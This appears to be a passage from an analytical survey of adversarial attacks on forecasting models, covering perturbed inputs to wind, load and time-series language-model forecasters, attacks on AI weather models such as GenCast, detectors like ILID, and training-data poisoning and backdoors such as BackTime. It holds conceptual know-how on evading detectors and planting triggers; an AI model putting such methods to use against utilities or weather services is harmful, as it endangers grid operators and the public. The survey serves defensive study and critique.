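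Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, compared calculated changes to wind speeds with random noise. They tested an LSTM that forecast the output of single Australian wind farms from recent output and eight hourly wind speeds. They also tested a convolutional network, a type of model designed for images, that forecast the output of all Germany's onshore wind farms from weather maps of 100 by 85 cells. The attacker knew the models' parameters and could change any wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. The errors below are root mean square errors, as a percentage of installed capacity.

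| Forecast | True wind speeds | Random noise | Calculated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farm | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| All Germany | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |

On the power curve of a common German turbine, a real change of 0.5 metres per second never alters output by more than 10% of capacity. The attack on the German model therefore exploited the network's sensitivity to particular changes in its inputs, not the physics of wind. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference between the two models. The linear formula is consistent with this, since it gives calculated changes about 3 times the effect of random noise for eight wind speeds, and about 200 times for the 42,500 in five hourly maps. However, the two models also differed in architecture and training data, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

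The comparison with noise was slightly uneven because the noise followed a bell curve. If its largest value was scaled to the limit, most cells changed by much less. The attack that maximised the error also used the true future output, which nobody has in advance. Attacks that steered the forecast towards a chosen line did not need it, and they worked too. The German forecast closely followed a rising, falling, flat or zigzag line of the attacker's choice. In one wind-farm example, the forecast came close to the target only when the changes were 20 times as large, and by then the false wind speeds had much the same shape as the false forecast.

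Training on perturbed examples, known as adversarial training, cut the German model's error under attack from 46.18% to 7.77%. Its error on unaltered data rose from 5.24% to 6.22%, which would make the operator's everyday forecasts less accurate. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so the error may be higher than 7.77% under a different kind.

Changing 42,500 numbers in weather maps may be no harder than changing the readings of a few meters, because the maps arrive together from one supplier. If the maps carried no digital signature, a man-in-the-middle attacker on that feed could alter every cell.

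Heinrich and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Ningkai Tang, Shiwen Mao and R. Mark Nelms, who attacked solar power forecasts only to make them less accurate, rather than to produce a particular false forecast.

### Forecasters built on language models

Researchers have recently turned to large pretrained forecasters, often called time-series language models. TimeLLM adapts a text model to series of numbers, and LLMTime writes the numbers out as text for a model such as GPT-4 to continue. Google's TimesFM and the commercial service TimeGPT were trained on numerical series from the start.

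*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a black-box attack on these models called DGA. The attacker sends the model a true series and a slightly altered one, then uses the difference between the two forecasts to estimate which changes would push the forecast towards a meaningless random sequence. Each input value could change by 2% of the dataset's mean. Ma and colleagues later used the same attack on electricity data from Northern Illinois, part of PJM's territory, and from Romania. The table shows mean absolute errors on normalised data. The ETTh2 rows, which use records from a Chinese electricity transformer, come from the first study and the rest from the second.

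| Data | Forecaster | True input | Random noise | DGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | TimeGPT | 0.297 | 0.301 | 0.312 |
| ETTh2 | LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.267 | 0.303 | 0.327 |
| ETTh2 | iTransformer (not a language model) | 0.296 | 0.302 | 0.308 |
| Northern Illinois | TimeGPT | 0.282 | – | 0.448 |
| Northern Illinois | TimesFM | 0.257 | – | 0.425 |
| Northern Illinois | TimeLLM | 0.480 | – | 0.555 |
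| Romania | TimeGPT | 0.154 | – | 0.423 |

On ETTh2, the attack raised TimeGPT's error by only 5%, about the same as for the much smaller iTransformer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that language-model forecasters are generally less robust than other models. Their electricity-transformer data support this for LLMTime, whose error rose by 22%, but hardly for TimeGPT. Plain noise also produced more than half of the rise for LLMTime. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and these results may not carry over to newer models.

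The second study's much larger effects probably come mostly from larger changes to the inputs. Ma and colleagues report a perturbation scale of 0.2, ten times the earlier limit if both papers define the scale in the same way. They did not compare the attack with noise. Their worst white-box attack on TimesFM with the Illinois data raised the error to 0.665. Knowing the model's parameters more than doubled the added error, which matters for a utility that runs a public model on its own machines.

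An attacker may not need to change the whole input. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six time-series foundation models using data from energy, health, sales and other fields. They limited both the size of each change and the share of time steps changed. Small changes could reverse a trend or add a steady drift, and changes to the most recent readings tended to have the most effect. Someone who gains control of a feed shortly before a forecast may therefore be able to do much of the possible damage. The study measures damage relative to each model's normal error, which Zhang and colleagues note can make an attack on a very accurate model look worse than it is.

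### What INTARG's factor of 2.42 means

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, studied an attacker who sees only recent data and chooses when to act. They report in their summary that the attack raises prediction error up to 2.42 times while acting in fewer than 10% of time steps. That increase is relative to an earlier attack that does not choose when to act, not to the error on true data.

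In tests of the INTARG attack, the attacker knew all the parameters of a small convolutional network that forecast household electricity use one minute ahead. The data came from one household in a public archive and 25 homes in Texas. INTARG caused forecast errors 1.08 to 2.42 times as large as those from an earlier attack, depending on the method and the size of the changes. The highest figure was for the Texas homes.

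Even this comparison may overstate INTARG's effect. The attack acts when the model's prediction interval, the range likely to contain the true value, is unusually wide. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues call a wide interval a sign of confidence, but they also explain that intervals widen when demand is volatile. The attack therefore probably happens when the forecast is least certain and would be worse anyway. The researchers measure error only on the attacked steps and do not give the error for the same steps without an attack, so we cannot tell how much of it INTARG caused. Timing plausibly matters, but these results do not show how much.

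### Detection and repair

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also tested a general-purpose detector against their attack, INTARG. The detector's F1 score never exceeded 0.27. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

ILID, a detector that Ma and colleagues published in December 2025, relies on the ability of time-series language models to accept inputs of any length. It runs the model on thinned versions of the input, such as only the odd-numbered hours and only the even-numbered hours, and compares the forecasts. True data usually give similar forecasts. A perturbation calculated for the full series loses its effect when half the values are missing, so the forecasts differ. ILID raises an alarm when their similarity falls below a threshold set on true data.

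In the main tests, on three forecasters and three datasets, ILID missed between 0 and 8.7% of attacked inputs and rejected between 0 and 7.2% of true ones. For TimesFM on the Illinois data, it missed 1% and rejected 3.9%, and it did equally well there against white-box attacks. Some tests used only 66 true inputs, so rejecting one of them raised the rejection rate by 1.5 percentage points.

A rejection rate of 3.9% means about one false alarm a day for an hourly forecast. If one input in a thousand were false, only about one alarm in 40 would be real, and staff might soon start to ignore the alarms.

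The tests by Ma and colleagues do not establish their claim that ILID resists attackers who adapt to it. In one test, the defender varied how the input was thinned while the attack stayed the same. In another, an existing attack changed only 40% of the values, and ILID caught slightly more of these inputs than before. Neither attacker looked for changes that would also work on the thinned series, which is the obvious response to this defence.

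When ILID rejects an input, the operator gets no forecast. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that also tries to restore the data. Six small models each check a different kind of evidence, such as the shape of the forecast or how well the forecasting model predicts the later part of its own input, and a seventh determines whether to reject the input. The system then smooths a rejected series, basing the amount of smoothing on a similar stretch of the same customer's history. If it finds no good match, it uses a simple forecast that carries recent values forward.

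The best version had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00 on three electricity datasets. Other versions scored as low as 0.78 against DGA. In a comparison of ways to combine the six models, the chosen method caught 96.2% of attacks and rejected 2.2% of true inputs. The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because half the test inputs were false and a detector that rejected everything would score 0.67. The system had also trained on examples of the two attack methods used in the test.

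Repair worked less well than detection. On consumption data from 12 regions or companies in PJM's territory, attacked with DGA, smoothing removed about half of the squared error the attack had added to TimeLLM's forecast, but only a tenth for TimesFM. In rare events, the system found a good enough match for only 55% of rejected inputs, and 9.7% of the repairs made the forecast worse, compared with 2.1% in normal conditions. Rare events include heatwaves, when grid operators most need the forecast.

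The audit is a separate step in which a language model searches device logs for attacks and cites the entries that support each alert. On simulated logs covering 30 days, the model found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts. It found only two of the four attacks in which a man-in-the-middle gradually altered measurements, the type closest to the tampering in these experiments.

Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings, but they tested the defence only against DGA and an existing generator of realistic anomalies, neither of which takes it into account. As with ILID, the reported rates apply to an attacker who ignores the detector.

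### From one model to a utility

In the tests by Ma and colleagues, TimeGPT received up to 30 days of hourly data at once, and the attacker could adjust all of it together. An attacker intercepting a live feed has to choose each false reading before the later ones exist. To change the whole history, the attacker would need access to the stored record or to the request sent to the forecasting service. A utility could detect a change to the request by comparing the request with its own copy of the record.

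Public datasets also omit much of what goes into a real forecast. Transformer records and household demand are convenient to study, but a utility forecasts a region's total demand, where false readings from a few household meters make little difference. The Swiss, German and Illinois data are closer to a utility's task, but none of the experiments on them included the range tests, backup instruments or manual corrections that a utility might use.

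Running several models, as PJM does, gives a utility some protection against finely calculated changes to its inputs, but less against a plain false reading in a shared feed. In the two-temperature example, averaging the model with weights of 60 and −40 with the one with weights of 10 and 10 halves the effect of the attack from 100 to 50 MW. The attack also moves the two forecasts 100 MW further apart, which could raise an alarm. But if the attacker makes both temperatures 1°C too high, both forecasts rise by 20 MW and averaging does not reduce the error.

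Electricity forecasting models differ in how much they depend on weather forecasts. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, compared eight models on three load datasets. Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model, was the most accurate with good weather forecasts but got worse as they became noisier, while TimesNet, which they trained from scratch, held up better under severe noise. They tested ordinary forecast error, not attacks, but a utility could run two such models side by side and investigate when their results diverge. The Swiss study shows that an attack can carry over from one network to another, though only between networks of the same type with the same training data. Transfer to a utility's mix of neural networks, pattern matching and rented models remains untested.

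None of these experiments included a person reviewing the forecast. Chen and colleagues argue that their false temperatures look enough like the true ones to pass inspection, but an operator also sees the load forecast and can compare it with the last similar day. A forecast 12% too high would probably prompt questions, but one 3% too high on a hot day might not. Heinrich and colleagues tested attacks that kept the German forecast within a chosen range. These mostly succeeded, but each range was a quarter of installed capacity wide. To get past an experienced operator, an attacker would have to stay within a much narrower range, where the operator's usual reserves may already cover the error.

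## Experiments that alter the observations behind weather forecasts

Energy, finance and public-health forecasts all use weather forecasts. Grid operators need them to predict demand for heating and cooling and the output of wind and solar farms. Traders use them to price electricity, gas and crops, and hospitals use them to prepare for heatwaves and storms. A false weather forecast can therefore affect a grid operator, a trading firm and a hospital on the same day, even if they share no other data. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who makes a weather model predict heavy rain in a farming region such as Iowa. Farmers delay planting, and the attacker profits from investments that gain from the disruption.

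In the load and wind-power experiments, attackers changed finished weather data, but other researchers have changed the data that a weather model starts from.

### From observations to a starting state

A weather model needs starting values for temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a regular grid, at many heights. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites do not measure at those points, and their measurements contain errors. Data assimilation fills the grid by using the observations to correct the earlier short-range forecast, called the background. For a single temperature at a single point, the calculation is

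analysis = b + K(y − b), with K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

Here b is the background, y is the observation, and σ_b and σ_o are their typical errors. If both errors are 1°C, K is one half. Suppose the true temperature and the background are both 15°C. A false reading of 18°C moves the analysis to 16.5°C. A false reading of 25°C probably has no effect, because weather centres discard observations that differ too much from the background.

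Real systems solve for millions of values together. They use much the same weighted least squares as a grid operator's state estimation, but with the background as an extra set of readings. Mutually consistent false readings can move a power-grid estimate by the full amount, but because of the background they move a weather analysis only part of the way.

AI weather models start from the finished analysis. Google's GenCast takes two states of the atmosphere 12 hours apart, generates the next one, and then uses that output to generate the one after. Google trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced through data assimilation. Physics-based models instead solve equations for the motion of the air in steps of seconds to minutes.

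### The attack on GenCast

The most widely applicable experiment is by Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. They changed the two starting states so that GenCast's forecast for a chosen place two days later became as extreme as possible. For each variable v, the changes δ_v had to satisfy

mean(δ_v) = 0 and sd(δ_v) ≤ 0.0025 σ_b,v

The changes to a variable had to average zero, and their standard deviation could be at most 0.25% of that of the background error. Imgrund and colleagues estimated the background error by comparing GenCast's one-step forecasts with ERA5. They meant the cap to represent control of one satellite. About 100 satellites supply data to ECMWF, so an average one accounts for about 1% of the observation error, and they chose 0.25% to be cautious.

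The tests of the attack used ERA5 data for 2022, at 100 sites drawn at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, each at a random time. Each forecast was the median of five GenCast runs on a one-degree grid. A forecast counted as "extreme" if its departure from the seasonal norm exceeded the 99th percentile of yearly maxima.

| Target | Average increase at the full 0.25% | Size of change that made the forecast extreme | Share detected at that size |
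|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% | 3.07% |
| Temperature | 24.6°C | about 0.08% | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | 221 mm | under 0.05% | 0.20% |

A wind of 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) is close to hurricane force. Places far from the equator needed somewhat larger changes, but these were still within the cap.

The detection rates come from a chi-square test, which raises an alarm when data vary more than they should. The test missed nearly all the attacks, even though it used the exact ordinary error, which is an unrealistic advantage. However, the rates apply to the smallest changes that made a forecast extreme, so the 221 mm of rain and the 0.20% detection rate come from different attacks.

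The detection rates also depend on the alarm's threshold. A test for excess variation always flags noisier data at least as often as it flags untampered data, so a detection rate of 0.20% implies a false-alarm rate of at most 0.20%, or fewer than two false alarms a year for a forecast issued twice a day. A weather centre could accept more false alarms to catch more attacks, though it would probably still catch only a minority.

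Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events by changing the data two and a half days before each peak. The altered forecast showed Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, releasing its rain at sea and weakening before it reached land. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack moved the predicted landfall from the New Orleans area to a place the attackers had chosen. The attack also erased a European heatwave of 2006, but less convincingly, because the forecast showed summer temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would be unlikely to accept. The researchers suggest that aiming for a particular temperature, rather than the lowest possible one, would avoid this.

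### Less than 0.1% of what?

In the experiment, the attacker could alter every value on the grid. The paper's abstract says that the attack changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", but this percentage refers to the size of the changes compared with the background error, not the share of measurements altered. If the background error in temperature were 1°C, the cap would be 0.0025°C, a change too small to transmit for a station that reports to the nearest tenth of a degree.

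Changes this small matter because there are so many of them. The attacker changes over 10 million values, more than 5 million in each of the two starting states. In the linear approximation used earlier for load forecasts, a calculated change to a single surface variable, with 65,160 grid points, has √65,160 or about 255 times the typical effect of a random change of the same size. Changing all 10 million values raises that factor to as much as 3,000. A factor in this range can make up for the cap on each change, which is one four-hundredth of the ordinary background error.

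The cap limits the spread over the whole grid, not the change at each point, so the attacker can concentrate the changes where they have the most effect. This freedom is modest, because even if all the change allowed in surface temperature went to a single point, it would be only about 0.64 times the typical background error there.

Getting such a pattern into the starting state is harder. Someone who has broken into the computer that stores the analysis could write it directly, and the experiment represents that case well. A satellite operator could not, because a satellite measures radiation, which the assimilation system converts into temperatures and humidities while fitting it to everyone else's observations. Imgrund and colleagues never altered a raw observation or ran an assimilation system. Their comparison with one satellite covers only the size of the changes and doesn't show that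 an attacker could choose 10 million of them.

The attacker must also calculate the changes before the real starting states exist, using an earlier forecast of them. That forecast is wrong by roughly the background error, which is 400 times the cap. Imgrund and colleagues mention this step but report no test of whether changes calculated this way still work. Weather centres issue new forecasts at least once or twice a day, so the attacker has to keep altering the data or the false storm will disappear from the next forecast.

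Assuming that the attacker knows the model completely is more reasonable here than in most of the load-forecasting experiments, because the developers of several leading weather models have published the models' parameters. An attacker without the parameters would have to learn from the model's forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for such a black-box attack, would take 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

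### Other AI weather models

The developers of FourCastNet, Nvidia's AI weather model, had already tested it by adding random noise to all 20 variables in the starting state. The average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original. Arif and colleagues compared the size of their own attack with noise of this kind. They calculated changes to surface temperature alone, with a total size 56.5% that of the noise, or 10.5% when they altered only a region of South America. Both attacks changed the forecast substantially.

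Arif and colleagues conclude that changes smaller than noise can do more harm than noise, but the comparison is misleading because the noise was spread over 20 variables while the calculated changes were concentrated in one. For each value altered, the calculated changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the global attack and twice as large in the regional one. If the figures are in FourCastNet's standardised units, a typical change was more than 10°C, which any meteorologist would notice. The regional attack also failed to produce the intended temperature pattern. They suspect that the model mixes information from neighbouring regions, diluting local changes.

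Deng and colleagues provide a better comparison. They trained a version of FourCastNet to forecast one variable at a time on a coarse global grid of 2,048 points. They then used an attack called FABLE to try to shift the forecast temperature of a small area by 9 to 10°C while leaving the rest of the map alone. FABLE puts most of the change into fine detail, which disturbs the broad weather pattern less. The average change to the input was about 0.2°C, but single values could change by much more. Random noise about 20 times as large missed the target temperature by 12 times as much and spoiled the forecast everywhere else. The direction of the changes therefore matters, at least on a coarse grid and when the attacker knows the model.

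Deng and colleagues also tried three general-purpose anomaly detectors. One based on principal components caught only 7% of the FABLE inputs, while Isolation Forest, which flags data points that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 95%. About a third of Isolation Forest's alarms were false, and the share would be far higher in practice, where attacks are rare. Still, such a large difference between detectors is a reason to doubt Imgrund and colleagues' conclusion that statistical detection is not viable, since they tested only one.

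Some attacks also damage the forecast in ways an expert might notice. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked cyclone forecasts by GraphCast, another Google model. They could steer the cyclone's track, but the temperature and wind fields around it became unrealistically smooth. By contrast, Imgrund and colleagues thought the weather in their altered Amphan forecast looked plausible throughout. GenCast produces sharper fields than GraphCast, which may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two models under the same attack.

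*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes an attacker who alters an AI model's finished forecast, rather than its starting state, before another program extracts a cyclone's track from it. A man-in-the-middle between a weather service and its customers could do this without having to deal with data assimilation. But the false track has to look natural, since a zigzag would reveal the attack.

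### How much of the weakness belongs to the atmosphere

Meteorologists were calculating the most damaging starting errors long before AI weather models existed. Suppose a small error δ in the starting state grows into Aδ after two days, where A is a matrix that describes how errors develop in that day's weather. The growth is

‖Aδ‖ / ‖δ‖

and the error that grows most is called the leading singular vector of A. It corresponds to the row of the two-temperature table in which one temperature goes up and the other goes down. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, explain that random noise need not grow at all, because growth depends on local conditions such as unstable air.

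ECMWF runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, to see how uncertain the forecast is. It makes the starting states differ by adding fast-growing errors called singular vectors, which it has used operationally since 1992, according to *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018). *Krylov Methods for Adjoint-Free Singular Vector Based Perturbations in Dynamical Systems* (2022) reports that ECMWF looks for the errors that grow most over 48 hours. That is also the lead time of the main GenCast attack. Some small changes to the starting state therefore grow quickly in physics-based models too.

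Some of the sensitivities of AI weather models are real features of the atmosphere. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used the AI model FuXi to calculate the starting errors that would most disturb five-day forecasts of 12 tropical cyclones. They then put the same errors into WRF, a widely used physics-based model. In both models, these errors grew faster than random ones. But they were equivalent to wind errors of nearly 1 metre per second, far larger than the changes allowed in the GenCast attack, so the experiment does not show that tiny changes found with an AI model would also disturb a physics-based one.

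An experiment that altered the starting state to improve forecasts, rather than harm them, suggests that part of the effect is specific to each model. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) found the changes with the same kind of slope calculation that an attacker would use. Changes calculated for GraphCast cut its ten-day forecast error by 86% on average over 732 starting times. Starting Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, from the same altered states cut its error by at most 21%. The altered states may therefore have partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults as well as describing the atmosphere more accurately, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Harmful changes may be just as specific to one model, though an attack over two days could carry over to other models better or worse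 than an improvement over ten.

AI and physics-based models also respond differently to very small errors. In a physics-based model, tiny errors grow fastest, multiplying many times within a day or two as they spread from small gusts and clouds to whole weather systems. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI models lack this effect and that their errors grow at the same moderate rate whether they start large or small. The cause is the training data, which leave out the small, fast motions. They tested this with four versions of Pangu-Weather that advance in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

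*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four newer models, including GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well. The comparison covers a single starting date.

In butterfly experiments, which add tiny errors without a target, AI models look more robust than physics-based ones. Yet a calculated change of similar size overturned GenCast's forecast, because an attacker can pick the most damaging combination out of millions. The missing butterfly effect may even help the attacker, since an AI model's smoother response makes the outcome easier to steer. In a physics-based model, a tiny change sets off small-scale disturbances that are hard to control two days ahead.

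AI has also greatly reduced the work and computing needed for the calculation. For a physics-based model, finding the most damaging errors usually requires a second program, called an adjoint model, which takes years of specialist work to build and maintain. The software behind an AI model computes the same slopes automatically. Pu and colleagues note that earlier cyclone studies were usually limited to less than 48 hours ahead because of the computing required.

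Part of the sensitivity therefore comes from the atmosphere itself. AI models probably add weaknesses of their own and make both sources of sensitivity easier to find. How much each contributes is unknown, because Imgrund and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would be to start a physics-based model from their altered states.

### Assimilation as safeguard or cover

Data assimilation filters out some tampering by discarding the most extreme values and pulling the rest towards the background. Imgrund and colleagues argue that it also hides tampering, because it is designed to allow for errors in every observation, so a false value of ordinary size does not stand out. They add that weather centres' quality checks, which are designed for natural faults, would not catch such subtle changes.

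Repetition complicates the picture. Each analysis produces the next background, so a false observation that moves today's analysis also moves the value against which tomorrow's observations are judged. Suppose that the weather does not change, that false observations receive weight K_f in each round and honest ones K_h, and that the false ones are always wrong by d. The error in the analysis then builds up from round to round until it reaches

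d × K_f / (K_f + K_h)

If the attacker controls every observation of some quantity, as could happen in a remote area with a single station, K_h is zero and the analysis eventually contains the whole error. If the attacker controls 1% of the total weight, a persistent error of 2°C moves the analysis by 0.02°C, however long it continues. Honest observations therefore limit the damage much more reliably than the background does.

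If the background error is 1°C, an error of 0.02°C is still eight times the cap in the GenCast experiment, so one satellite could plausibly cause changes of the required size. Producing the required pattern would be difficult, because a satellite that always reads 2°C too high shifts everything in the same direction. To produce the pattern, the attacker would have to work out how the assimilation system turns each reading into grid values and then run that calculation backwards. Pooled checks across stations and satellites are also best at finding constant errors.

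The AI model acts as a second filter. Vonich and Hakim describe AI weather models as powerful denoisers, in which fine-grained disturbances to the starting state may die out in the first forecast step. This helps to explain why random noise has so little effect. The filtering is a weaker defence against a calculated attack, which uses the model's gradients to find changes that survive.

The evidence suggests that assimilation helps protect against crude tampering, such as the suspected heating of the Paris airport thermometer. It may do little against a patient attacker who controls many observations. The experiments here don't show how well it works between these extremes, because none of them includes assimilation.

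### Checking against a physics-based forecast

A weather centre could check an AI forecast of extreme weather against one from a physics-based model, but Imgrund and colleagues consider this insufficient for two reasons. If an attacker has hidden a real storm, the AI model predicts nothing unusual, so nobody asks for the second forecast. When the two forecasts disagree, the AI model may be right, since such models sometimes predict extreme events earlier.

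The first objection applies only to centres that run the physics-based model on demand. ECMWF has both an AI ensemble and a physics-based one, so its forecasters could compare them every day and would see a storm that appears in only one. The second objection is stronger, because the two kinds of model often disagree even when nobody has tampered with the data. If they disagree two days before a possible hurricane, forecasters have reason to check the data again but still don't know which forecast to believe.

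A more basic problem is that both models usually start from the same analysis. Comparing their forecasts can reveal changes that exploit a fault in one model, as part of the GenCast attack may have done, but not changes that grow in the real atmosphere, like the cyclone errors that Pu and colleagues transferred from FuXi to WRF. Those changes would make both forecasts wrong in the same way, so only observations that the attacker does not control could expose them.

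An attacker might also prepare for a comparison between models. In their latest experiment, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's forecast and Pangu-Weather's. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. An attacker could reverse this rule and keep only changes that worsen both forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) likewise warns that adversarial examples can carry over between models, so checking a forecast against a second AI model does not always expose tampering. A physics-based model is probably a better check, because it is less like the model under attack and the attacker would need far more computing power to include it in the search.

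### Forecasting directly from observations

Developers have begun to build end-to-end models, which produce a forecast from raw observations without a separate assimilation step. Imgrund and colleagues expect these models to make attacks easier, because an attacker could calculate how each reading affects the forecast. Their own attack would no longer have to get a chosen pattern through data assimilation, which is its main practical obstacle.

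The attacker would still control only some of the readings. If all inputs mattered equally, controlling 1% of them would give the attacker 1% of the effect for the same size of change. But real observations contain errors hundreds of times larger than the cap on changes in the GenCast experiment, so the attacker could make each change that much larger without leaving the normal range. By this rough calculation, one satellite might be enough.

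Much would depend on which checks the developers keep from the older system. Without a background forecast, a model has no separate expected value with which to correct or reject a false reading. A weather centre could still check the observations against a background forecast before passing them to the model, but it would lose some of the speed and simplicity that make end-to-end forecasting attractive. End-to-end models would also allow a more realistic experiment than any so far, in which researchers alter only one satellite's readings and keep the changes within its normal error.

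## Experiments that poison training data and context data

An attacker who poisons training data may want to make forecasts less accurate in general, bias them in one direction for as long as the model is in use, or plant a backdoor, which changes the forecast only when a chosen pattern appears in the input. Adding random errors is an inefficient way to reduce accuracy, because training averages over thousands of readings and errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so a small share of false readings can bias every later forecast.

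### Bias and robust regression

Suppose an archive holds 100 comparable days, all with a true load of 1,000 megawatts, and an attacker changes the recorded load for five of them to 1,400. The mean rises to 1,020 megawatts, while the median stays at 1,000. A model that forecasts the mean will be 2% too high every day.

Ordinary least-squares regression behaves like the mean, because squaring makes an error of 400 megawatts count 100 times as much as an error of 40. L1 regression minimises the sum of absolute errors and behaves like the median. Huber's method is a compromise that squares errors up to a cutoff and counts larger ones only in proportion to their size. With a cutoff of 50 megawatts, its estimate m for the example satisfies

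95 (m − 1,000) = 5 × 50

which gives 1,002.6 megawatts. The result would be the same if the false days showed 14,000 megawatts instead of 1,400.

| False days out of 100 | Mean | Huber's method | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,020 | 1,003 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 1,160 | 1,033 | 1,000 |
| 51 | 1,204 | 1,352 | 1,400 |

Once false days outnumber true ones, the robust methods treat the true days as outliers and do worse than the mean. Real loads vary from day to day, so the median starts to move well before false days reach a majority. If the true loads were spread evenly between 900 and 1,100 megawatts, 40 false days at 1,400 would raise the median to about 1,067.

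Small falsifications get past Huber's method more easily. If the attacker adds only 40 megawatts to each of 40 days, every error stays below the cutoff and the estimate rises by 16 megawatts, as much as the mean does. Jiao, Tang and colleagues adapted Huber's method to load forecasting in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, and they likewise point out that carefully designed attacks, unlike extreme outliers, are not easy to spot.

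In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) multiplied past loads from a public forecasting competition by random factors, then forecast demand a year ahead with four types of model. Support vector regression was the most robust. It ignores errors inside a tolerance band and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of extreme values much as Huber's method does. Ordinary linear regression was nearly as robust, followed by a neural network and a fuzzy regression. All four models failed when the attack was large.

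In 2019, members of the same group tried L1 regression and a version of least squares that repeatedly reduces the weight of badly fitting readings. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, report that these methods beat the earlier models but still could not forecast accurately under large attacks, especially when more than 40% of the data were false. That is below the 50% at which the median fails in the simple example, as expected when loads vary.

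Their own model first fits an L1 regression and then gives each reading a weight of

β = e^(−u), with u = |error − median error| / typical spread of the errors

If the median error is 20 megawatts and the typical spread is 10, a false reading with an error of 400 has a u of 38 and gets almost no weight. But a true reading from an unusual heatwave, with an error of 50, keeps only 5% of its weight. Because the typical spread is a median, half of all readings have a u of at least 1 and keep at most 37% of their weight, even when nobody has tampered with the archive. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some true readings lose too much weight. In tests that falsified most of the load history, their model was more accurate than the 2019 methods, but those methods had already failed at that level of tampering, so the model's forecasts may still have been too inaccurate for a utility to use.

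### How a forecasting model learns a backdoor

A forecasting model learns by comparing its forecasts with the archived readings that came next. To plant a backdoor, an attacker picks moments in the archive. The attacker writes a short pattern, the trigger, into the readings before each moment and a false continuation, the target, into the readings after it. The trigger might be a slight dip in the evening load and the target a morning peak that never happened. During training, the model learns that the peak follows the dip. When the attacker writes the same dip into the live feed months later, the model forecasts a peak.

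Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, proved what a model trained on squared errors learns from such an archive. If Δ is the difference between the false continuation and the true one, then in the ideal case of unlimited data

forecast after a trigger − correct forecast = average of Δ after that trigger

The attacker can disguise the trigger and make each false continuation look different, but the average difference must be nonzero for a backdoor to exist.

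Robust regression offers little protection here. In the earlier example, the false days did not move the median because true days outnumbered them. But after a well-chosen trigger, nearly every continuation in the archive is false, so the attacker controls both the mean and the median. The main tests by Obioma and colleagues support this, because their models minimised a form of Huber's error measure and still learned the backdoors.

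### BackTime and its successors

In 2024, Lin and colleagues presented BackTime, the first backdoor attack on models that forecast many series at once. A neural network designs the triggers, and the attacker places them at moments when a stand-in model forecasts badly. The attacker has the whole training archive but does not know which model the victim will train on it.

In the standard test, the attacker poisons 30% of the series, starting a poisoning event at 3% of time steps. Each event changes 11 readings in a row, so the attacker falsifies up to a third of each affected series, or about a tenth of the archive.

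Obioma and colleagues tested BackTime with six types of model on traffic, weather and electricity data. They counted an attack as a success if the forecast was closer to the attacker's target than to what actually happened. The trigger raised the share of forecasts that met this condition from 15.1% to 79.5%.

The poisoned models were supposed to stay accurate on ordinary data, but on electricity data their average error was 611, compared with 369 for models trained on the untampered archive. A utility with an older model for comparison would probably notice an error two thirds higher. On traffic data, the poisoning harmed ordinary forecasts much less.

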